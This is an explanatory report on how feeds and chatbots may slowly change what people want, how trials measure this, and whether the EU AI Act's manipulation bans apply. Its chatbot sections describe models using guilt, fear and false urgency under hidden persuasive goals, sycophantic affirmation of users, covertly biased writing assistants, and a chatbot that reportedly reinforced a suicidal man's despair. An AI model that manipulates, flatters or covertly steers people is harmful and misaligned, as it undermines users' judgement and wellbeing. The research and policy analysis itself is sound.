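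But a trial too weak to rule out a large effect is not evidence for one. Cunningham himself doubts that social media is the main cause of the rise in hostility. Hostility had been growing for two decades before social media existed, it grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same platforms show no similar rise.

Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. An average shift of 0.02 SD might mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in fifty, perhaps Ana, moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest didn't move. Nyhan and colleagues looked for groups that were unusually affected and found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons, but they could only test groups they had thought of in advance.

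Personalisation also makes change harder to measure, because a feed can influence different people in different ways. If it draws Ana into trading and her neighbour into gardening, a survey about money might show no average change, even though the feed has changed how both spend their evenings. Political surveys can partly avoid this problem by scoring how extreme people's views are, whichever side they are on, but hobbies and ambitions have no obvious equivalent measure.

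### The missing baseline

In a randomised trial, the control group stands in for the baseline, but in all of these trials both groups had already used social media, often for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or effects that build up over years. If the feed had already changed people by 2020, then both groups had been changed before a three-month trial began, and comparing them would not reveal that earlier change.

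Participants who received a chronological feed in the Meta trial spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also use algorithms to select content, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The trial therefore compared one company's algorithm with a mixture that included its competitors'. This makes it a poor way to find out what algorithms in general have done, though a reasonable way to find out what a ban on Facebook's algorithm would do.

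The control group's feed can also change during a trial. While the 2020 trials were running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent over that period. Guess and colleagues had reported that such content was 41 percent less common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. Much of that gap may have come from the temporary changes, so it may not hold for the feed in a normal year.

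Bagchi and colleagues are cautious about how large this problem was, since their data used a different definition of untrustworthy sources and did not cover exactly the same dates. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It means that the trial compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that had unusually little content from untrustworthy sources, but it does not show that the trial missed a real change in attitudes.

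Effects can also spread between the groups. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts by friends whose own feeds are algorithmic, as Iyer notes. Suppose half of Ana's new interest in trading came from her own feed and half from friends whose feeds had made them keen. A trial that changed only her feed would measure only the first half, because people in both groups have such friends. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole towns or circles of friends to one feed, but people in the same town resemble one another, so such a trial needs even more participants.

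### Has the system learned a taste or taught it?

A company could try using its own records instead of surveys. Suppose its software gave Ana a 10 percent chance of watching a trading clip in her first month and a 60 percent chance two years later, and both estimates were accurate. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, point out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether the system has learned something about them, whether they have changed or learned something themselves, or whether the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Ana may always have had a taste for risk that the software took time to detect, or she may have taken up trading because a colleague did, or the clips may have given her the taste.

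An investigator can test whether Ana's tastes changed by running the current model on her early records. If they didn't change, a model that predicts her well now should also fit what she did in the first month, when the older model did badly. If it fits her recent choices but not her early ones, she has probably changed. The test is imperfect because she couldn't click on trading clips before the feed showed her any. It also doesn't show who changed her. To find that out, the company would have to withhold trading clips from a random group of similar users and see whether they took up trading anyway.

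### How much people's answers move by themselves

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

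On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when four features favoured each. So even with no feed involved, the same person sometimes answers a life-and-death question differently within a fortnight.

In a randomised trial, chance changes in people's answers affect both groups equally, so they don't create a false effect, but they do make a real one harder to detect. If a fifth of the variation in answers is noise, the trial of Ana's feed would need 49,000 people per group instead of 39,200.

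Slow change is even harder to measure in one person. Suppose Ana answered 20 questions about her priorities at 34 and again at 36, and each answer had a one in ten chance of changing for no lasting reason. About two answers would then change by chance, so two changed answers wouldn't show that her priorities had shifted. Asking her several times at each age would help separate a lasting shift from a temporary one, but it wouldn't show that the feed caused the shift, which a court may want a single plaintiff to prove.

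Some of the movement was more than noise, because some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been tired and taken short cuts, or may have worked out what they really thought. Their choices alone can't show which, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. The experiment lasted only days and used members of the public, not doctors, so it can't show how far moral preferences drift over two years.

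### What better evidence would take

A panel study that randomly assigned people to different feeds and asked them about their values every three months for two years could show which column of the table is closest to the truth. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users, whom the feed has not yet had time to change.

Slow change is hard to measure because participants drop out of long studies. The X study lost 18 percent of its participants between the first survey and the last, seven weeks later. In the kidney experiment, 1,227 people passed the attention checks but only 132 completed all five sessions. If the people who leave a feed study are the ones the feed has changed most, results based on those who stay will be wrong.

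A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler version of its product. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US in 2020, so holding out one in a thousand would give a group of 231,000. The company could compare the group's behaviour with everyone else's for years. Surveying them would be harder, since only 1.3 percent of people who saw the invitation to one of the Meta trials agreed to join. At that rate, about 3,000 of them would take part. That is far too few to detect a shift of 0.02 SD after a month, but enough to tell the first two columns of the table apart after a year.

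The X study suggests that a holdout group should consist of new users, because people who have used the algorithm for years would still follow the accounts they found through it. The group would also have to give permission, because two years on a different feed is a lot to impose on people without telling them, even if that feed turns out to be better.

Outside researchers need access to data as well. Bagchi and colleagues complain that platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew researchers were studying it could improve its feed until the study ended. A dated public log of changes would let researchers see when a control group had shifted. Bagchi and colleagues thought that the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed US law could open platforms to independent audits if governments enforced both laws properly. When they wrote in 2024, access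 was getting worse. X and Reddit had become less transparent, and Facebook had not updated one of its main research datasets since 2022.

For now, researchers have to choose between scale and independence. The Meta trials had large samples and exact records of what people saw, but according to the UTS commentary, the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Gauthier and colleagues needed no permission, but most of their participants self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and the sample was too small to show reliably who was most affected.

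Results also go out of date. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the US in April 2025, so nobody could repeat the misinformation trial there today. A two-year study would face this problem while it was still running, because the feed would change after people had agreed to test it.

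## Experiments with chatbots and writing assistants

Researchers who study chatbots depend less on the companies than researchers who study feeds do. They can build a writing tool on a commercial language model, give it hidden instructions to favour one side, and recruit people online to use it. Most of these experiments lasted minutes and measured opinions about policy. A few followed people for weeks or months, and one came close to measuring what people want.

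### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made one group's assistant argue that social media is good for society and the other's argue that it is bad.

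People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who took four to six minutes leaned towards the assistant's view. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The average shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. When the assistant contradicted people's own opinions, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

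Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people to test whether AI writing suggestions change opinions simply by teaching people new arguments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some received AI suggestions in favour of the tests, some read a list of the same arguments before they began, and some had no help. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions.

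In the second experiment, the researchers recorded opinions weeks beforehand, then asked people to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change.

People may infer their opinions from what they write. Williams-Ceci suggests two other possibilities, that people adjust their opinions to match what they wrote or that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. But the opinions of people who rejected every suggestion also shifted, so using the assistant's words can't be the whole explanation.

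These are mostly changes in beliefs and judgements. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes an auto-complete suggestion that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who comes to believe that may oppose executions without any change in their values. Neither team tested whether the shifts lasted.

The people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of their writing because they could delete or change any suggestion. But several admitted that their text had drifted from what they first meant to argue. Being able to reject each suggestion didn't prevent the drift because it happened over many sentences, much as a viewer can skip any clip and still end up with different tastes.

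### One editor for a whole network

Commercial assistants can favour one side without hidden instructions. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and told them to preserve the original meaning. The models' versions still leaned in consistent directions, for instance towards gun control and against atheism.

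The researchers then used a mathematical model to ask what happens if many people on a social network use the same editor. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person updates it like this:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in friends' posts

Here λ is how stubborn the person is. The AI edits the posts before friends read them, so its bias enters the second term at every step.

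Suppose the average opinion is 0.50 and the AI editor moves every post a fifth of the way towards 0.70. The first round of posts then averages 0.54, a bias of 0.04. Friends read those posts, change their minds a little and write new ones, which the AI edits again. If everyone has the same stubbornness, λ = 0.3, and friends influence one another equally, the average opinion settles at about 0.56. With λ = 0.1, it settles at about 0.63, a shift more than three times the original bias. In simulations on a real network of Twitter connections, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing.

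Tsirtsis and colleagues measured bias in real models but simulated people's opinions, assuming that people move towards what their friends post. If that assumption is roughly right, trials that study one user at a time will miss much of the effect, as they can with feeds.

They also showed that a bias can be traced. X has a feature that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, and in a reconstruction of it, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time, and could no longer detect the bias when they removed the one that called for "challenging mainstream narratives". An investigator could therefore attribute a slant in the software to a single design choice, which is much easier than showing that the software changed Ana.

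### How long political persuasion lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test of open argument. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

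A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a similar result from experiments with voters in three countries, where part of the effect lasted more than a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

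Together, the two studies suggest that a conversation loses more than half its effect within a month and most of the rest within a year, though they used different models and issues. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but Ana talks to her chatbot every day, and neither study tested whether repeated conversations renew the effect faster than it fades.

Both studies point mainly to changed beliefs. People's views shifted more when a persuader made more checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. About 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive setups of the 2025 study were inaccurate, and participants in the later study largely could not tell which claims were false.

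The later study also tested behaviour. People talked to an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect any effect of either, so there was no sign that the AI had lastingly changed how much people wanted to give.

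### Moral outlook

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a more lasting shift in values than the one Rahman and colleagues found, which soon faded. One chatbot favoured deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, and another favoured utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences.

Two weeks later, people who had used the deontological chatbot had moved partway back toward their original views but were still more deontological than at the start. Among those who had used the utilitarian one, the shift had not declined significantly. This is closer to a change in values than anything in the political studies, because a moral principle is a standard for judging many choices. But each comparison included only about 60 people, and two weeks is a short time over which to measure a change in values. The study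 also measured change against people's own earlier answers, and answers can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

### A month with a chatbot

Longer trials have focused on loneliness and attachment. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

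By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time with other people. It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change, because there was no group without a chatbot. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. But people chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led them to use it more.

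There is also some evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long trial in which people who talked to a chatbot were less lonely afterwards than a control group on four of the seven days, although loneliness also fell in the control group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a change in what people want. It uses a distinction from addiction research between liking, or how pleasant an experience is, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes he hardly enjoys.

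The researchers adjusted the internal workings of a language model to produce five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but people had become more attached. Each week they felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

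When people increasingly want something they enjoy less, that is good evidence that their preferences have changed, and new information about the chatbot would not easily explain it. However, the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and wanting to keep a familiar routine is not the same as craving it. Kirk and colleagues measured intentions at the end of the month, so the new wish may have faded soon afterwards. Their participants were also adult volunteers under close supervision, so the results are a poor guide to how chatbots affect the young users at the centre of lawsuits against chatbot companies.

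The trials suggest that a company training a chatbot on ratings from first conversations would favour a warm personality and overestimate how much people like it after a month. People liked moderately warm versions most and also became most attached to them, so a company that wanted its chatbot to be pleasant could easily make people more attached to it without trying to.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

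*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes process harms from outcome harms, which these experiments tend to conflate. A process harm occurs when a system tries to get around someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. An outcome harm occurs when the person ends up with beliefs or behaviour that are bad for them. If a chatbot tries to frighten Ana into buying a fund and she dismisses the attempt, only a process harm has occurred.

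Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt, fear or false urgency. Another had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

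In the policy conversations, the first version used at least one of the tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies, and the second did so in 8.8 percent, even though nobody had asked it to. But the more manipulative version often changed no more minds than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Effects were largest in finance and smallest in health.

Reading transcripts alone would give a regulator a poor idea of how much people had changed, but measuring only the change would count honest persuasion along with manipulation. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, since its ban on manipulative AI applies only when the system causes significant harm or is likely to.

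In the supplement task, people said which of two products they preferred, but their answers probably depended on what they now believed about the benefits and side effects. Akbulut and colleagues measured everything right after the conversation, and the products were invented, so the evaluation can't show a lasting or harmful change in what people want.

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers used automated tools to search about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that users might form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. They found a severe risk of distorted value judgements in roughly one conversation in 2,100. In one pattern they describe, the chatbot gives definitive moral verdicts on people in the user's life.

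One in 2,100 is rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 such cases in that time. However, the researchers classified conversations by their potential to distort and did not follow users to see whether their values had changed. A user who asks for a verdict on her sister may ignore it or may already have reached the same one.

Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for distortion. An experiment in *Science*, described in The Transmitter, suggests one reason. Eleven AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 percent more often than people did, and participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more willing to return for them. Many called these models objective or fair. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot hasn't distorted someone's judgement.

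### Do warnings help?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, a member of the team, said that "nothing helped". Labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive either, according to the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

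Other warnings have worked better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed, and suspicion of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* finds that warnings can reduce the bias people pick up from AI. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people who had worked with a biased AI on simulated medical diagnoses kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it.

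One possible explanation is that a specific reason to distrust a source works better than a general caution. A writing assistant may also be harder to resist than an opponent in a debate, because its suggestions appear while people are still deciding what to say.

However, an effective warning can keep people from correcting false beliefs. In the economics experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful, and people who distrusted it were more likely to keep their misconceptions. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found a related problem with software that corrects misinformation. Participants expected the software to be right only about 70 percent of the time, and their beliefs after a correction still depended heavily on their earlier views.

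### Corrections and reflection

Chatbots' ability to persuade can also be useful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and one in which they talked people into them. A rule against chatbots changing anyone's mind would prevent both.

Chatbots may also help people think about their own thinking. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble (roughly, more willing to accept that they might be wrong). Among the 400 participants, the gain over a control group was about 0.4 standard deviations, and it had not faded after 14 days.

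Intellectual humility is a general attitude to one's own opinions, so this change is arguably deeper than a new view on fracking. It also lasted at least as long as the trial tracked it. Most people would still find it less troubling than growing attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less. A person who learned exactly how the guided conversation worked could still value what she gained from it, as Colburn's test for covert influence requires. Ana might welcome a chatbot that questioned how sure she was about trading, if she knew that was its purpose.

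## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a short list of AI practices outright. Two of the bans come close to covering cases like Ana's. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI that manipulates or deceives people into harmful behaviour, and Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits vulnerable people. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking either ban.

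The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that generates recommendations, so it covers feeds as well as chatbots. But each ban has several conditions, and Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, stresses in its short guide *Forbudt brug af AI* that a case has to meet all of them.

| Condition | Manipulation, 5(1)(a) | Exploitation, 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means | "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | A vulnerability due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" |
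| Aim or result | Distortion is "the objective, or the effect" | Same |
| Behaviour | "materially distorting" it | Same |
| Decision | "appreciably impairing" the ability to decide in an informed way, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | No such condition |
| Harm | "significant harm", caused or reasonably likely | Same |

### A technique or a vulnerability

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too fast for anyone to notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques. Under Recital 29, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble, a technique can count even if people are aware of it, as long as it still deceives them or they can't control or resist it. Ana knew that software chose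 her clips, but seeing one winning trader after another may have misled her anyway.

The word "purposefully" looks like a bigger obstacle, because nobody at the company planned to change what she cares about. However, the Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as applying even where nobody intends to manipulate. According to the recital, the company need not intend the significant harm either. Regulators may be unable to presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion came from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. A stock market boom would be such a factor, but showing more trading clips after one idle pause is part of how the feed itself works. Krook (2025) concludes in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that intention in the Act amounts to reasonable foreseeability. A court might still give "purposefully" more weight, since a recital helps to interpret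 an article but can't override it.

The ban on exploitation doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it protects only people with certain vulnerabilities. The recital gives the examples of people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. Ana is healthy and in her thirties, and she has money to invest, so this ban does not protect her.

Many of the weaknesses that software can detect are temporary and have nothing to do with age, disability or poverty. Krook, drawing on the legal scholar Tegan Cohen, points out that AI can process data in real time and target people at their weakest moments. One of his examples is a music service that detects a break-up and prolongs the sadness by recommending sad songs. A break-up doesn't obviously count as a "social or economic situation", so a lawyer would probably have to rely on the ban on manipulation instead.

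Parliament's 2023 draft would also have protected people's "known or predicted personality traits". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* recommended extending this to all psychological traits, including how suggestible a person is. The final wording of the exploitation ban doesn't mention personality.

### Which decision?

To apply the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to identify a decision that someone would not otherwise have made. The wording closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has a similar test. The best candidate in Ana's case is her decision to open a trading account. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* suggests that an informed decision requires four things: the person understands the choice, has accurate information, is free from manipulation, and knows how AI is influencing her. Ana understood what a trading account was, but she had poor information about the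 odds and didn't know that her feed had selected winners to show her.

An investigator would find it harder to show that Ana would not have opened the account without the feed. Millions of people start trading without one, and the investigator can't observe what she would have done.

The ban doesn't cover her drift away from her friends, because she never decided on it. She skipped one festival meeting because she was tired and another because she was busy, and after a year the others stopped inviting her. A legal test that requires an impaired decision won't cover changes that happen without one.

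### How much harm?

Even if a regulator could prove everything else, Ana's case would fail because she hasn't suffered significant harm. The recital describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Suppose she has lost €400 in two years but can afford it, isn't ill, and is content with her life. Caring less about old friends is not a recognised harm unless it damages her health.

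The recital includes "harms that may be accumulated over time", so a regulator can add up two years of small harms instead of judging each clip separately. But only harms count toward the total, so a long series of harmless changes in taste would still amount to no harm.

In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how to apply the bans. They are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and each case needs its own assessment. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, context, cumulative effects and scale, as well as how vulnerable the affected people are, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be undone.

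It is hard to say whether harm can be undone when the harm is a change in what someone wants. Ana could sell her shares this afternoon and ring her friends tonight, so in one sense the harm is reversible, but she doesn't want to do either. Changing the software might not help either. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the views of people who were used to it.

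An argument based on the number of people affected is more promising. Under the Danish guide, harm can be serious either for one person or because it affects many people. If two million users each lost €400 because of the feed, their total loss would be €800 million. The feed could then be illegal because of its effect on users as a group, even though Ana's own loss was too small to count as serious harm. A regulator could also prove the average effect with a randomised trial, without working out what any one user would have done otherwise.

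The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists among its main takeaways that advertising personalised to someone's preferences is not manipulative in itself. This is sensible when a keen hiker sees an advert for hiking boots, but less reassuring when the same company's feed created the preference that the advert matches.

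### A chatbot that reinforces a mood

Krook thinks the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations with chatbots, even though it covers harm that builds up over time. His main concern is a chatbot that reflects a user's low mood back to them for weeks, months or years. Each conversation can seem insignificant while the user gradually gets worse.

His central case is a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The man was very anxious about climate change, and the chatbot reportedly kept reinforcing his despair. His widow believes he would still be alive without it.

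Krook thinks the Act could be read to make such a chatbot illegal, but he sees several obstacles. The company wanted to offer a friendly and engaging product, not to harm anyone, and it gained nothing from losing a user. The man was already in distress, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. His death was clearly a harm, but if a chatbot merely kept someone gloomy for a year, a regulator would also have to prove harm.

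Krook sees the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, as some support for a claim based on accumulated effects. The coroner found that she took her own life while depressed and harmed by material she had seen online, and that the platforms had selected some of this material without her asking for it. The finding shows that an official can attribute harm to a long series of posts rather than to any single one. But a coroner doesn't decide who is legally liable, and a British inquest doesn't bind the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

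One remedy would be to classify therapy chatbots as "high-risk", a category with stricter duties than most AI systems have. Krook thought this unlikely to happen soon. The European Commission considered the same idea, after one member state raised it, in its first review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). It concluded that the most harmful self-help chatbots might already fall under the two bans and that most of the others don't fit the current high-risk categories. It plans to monitor them and collect more evidence.

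### Does it help to know that it is AI?

The Commission also expects the Act's disclosure duties to reduce some of the risks from self-help chatbots. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content. These duties began on 2 August 2026. Companies had until 2 December to add marks that software can read to the output of older generative systems (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

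Krook doubts that disclosure protects people from slow emotional influence. Users of the original Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, became attached to it although they knew it was a machine. He also cites a study funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when it was labeled as using AI. Other studies he cites found that people trusted advice less when they knew it came from an algorithm, so the effect of a label seems to depend on the setting.

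The disclosure duties in Article 50 would do little for Ana in any case. She already knows that her chatbot is a chatbot, and a feed that only ranks clips made by other people probably has nothing to disclose. She doesn't know that the feed is tuned for viewing time or that its choice of clips has drifted, and an "AI" label wouldn't tell her.

### Should the ban protect preferences too?

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman, 2023) proposed extending the ban from distorted behaviour to distorted preferences. The paper commented on Parliament's draft, but the final Act also covers only distorted behaviour. It warned that a system could distort someone's preferences and that the harmful behaviour might follow only much later. A regulator who looks only for distorted behaviour would find nothing when the preferences changed.

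Suppose Ana's feed gives her a taste for risk one spring. She hardly acts on it until the following autumn, when a broker offers her a loan to trade with. She accepts and loses €20,000. An investigator would naturally start with the broker and might never look at the feed that made the offer attractive.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman also argue that even someone who cares only about behaviour should pay attention to preferences, because preferences and behaviour affect each other.

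The Act sets no time limit between a manipulative technique and the decision it causes, so in principle the ban already covers Ana's loan. The proposal's practical advantage is that a regulator could act at T1, before anyone had lost money, for example if a trial showed that a feed was giving its users a lasting taste for financial risk.

How much this would achieve depends on whether lawmakers kept the harm condition. If they did, the regulator would still have to show that the new preference was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It could plausibly show this for a taste for risky loans but not for a waning interest in a neighbourhood festival, so most of what happened to Ana would remain legal. If lawmakers dropped the condition, the ban would become extremely broad. Under the definition of preferences that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman use, an advert that made people slightly fonder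 of a brand of lemonade would change a preference, and a court would have to decide whether the advert had distorted that preference.

"Distort" also implies an undistorted preference to compare with. For decisions, the Act provides a rough version of this comparison, between what the person did and what they would otherwise have done. For preferences, lawmakers or courts would have to decide what counts as undistorted.

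### The case for a narrow ban

Critics of a broader ban can argue that the present one is already too vague. The Act doesn't define "manipulative", and "appreciably" and "significant" are matters of degree. A company that wants to know whether its feed is legal has to rely on a recital and on guidelines that don't bind a court. The vagueness matters more because a fine of 7 percent of turnover could exceed a year's profit. Cautious companies might remove anything that moves people emotionally, including charity appeals and chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

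Defenders can point to several limits that reduce this risk. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Lawful psychological treatment is also outside the ban. The most important limit is the harm condition, which protects the novelist, the campaigner and the lemonade advertiser because they are unlikely to seriously injure anyone. Ana's case fails on the same condition, so lawmakers can't relax it for her without weakening the others' protection.

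A second objection is that nobody could prove most breaches. The Commission's review shows this problem even with scams, where the harm is financial and often happens within days. The bans apply only if there is a plausible causal link between the AI system and a significant financial loss. That link is easy to show for a fake video of a relative asking for money, but usually not for a feed that slowly altered someone's tastes. A ban that nobody can enforce may also give people a false sense of security.

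This objection is strong against relying on individual cases but weaker against rules about whole groups of users. A company with millions of users can compare random groups of them for years, so the obstacle to studying groups is access to the company's data, more than any limit on what could be known.

When the Commission consulted a group of member states' representatives, most of those present saw no need to amend the list of bans, and nine states confirmed this in writing. The governments' main reason was that they had almost no experience of enforcement, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the present wording is adequate. In a wider consultation, slightly more than 10 percent of the 547 responses proposed new bans.

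The review's method was also more likely to find sudden harms than gradual ones. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a database that relies mostly on news reports, which cover events such as a fake video or a wrongful arrest but not a woman's gradual loss of interest in a festival. The Commission did flag addictive design and AI companions for monitoring after respondents to the consultation raised them. It believes that the bans already cover the most harmful cases of addictive design and that other EU laws may cover more.

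### Enforcement so far

According to the Commission, the rules for enforcing the bans began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans did. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a decision finding a breach of either ban. In *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), the Danish agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. The Act's first enforcement test at EU level concerns lab incidents rather than either ban, judging by the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

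The EU is still building its capacity to investigate. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Commission's AI Office is gaining 38 staff and that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in technology companies. That channel could help expose slow preference change, because a company's own staff are the most likely to have seen a test showing that its feed changes what users want.

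Time limits also matter, because a change that takes two years to develop may take several more to document. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total.

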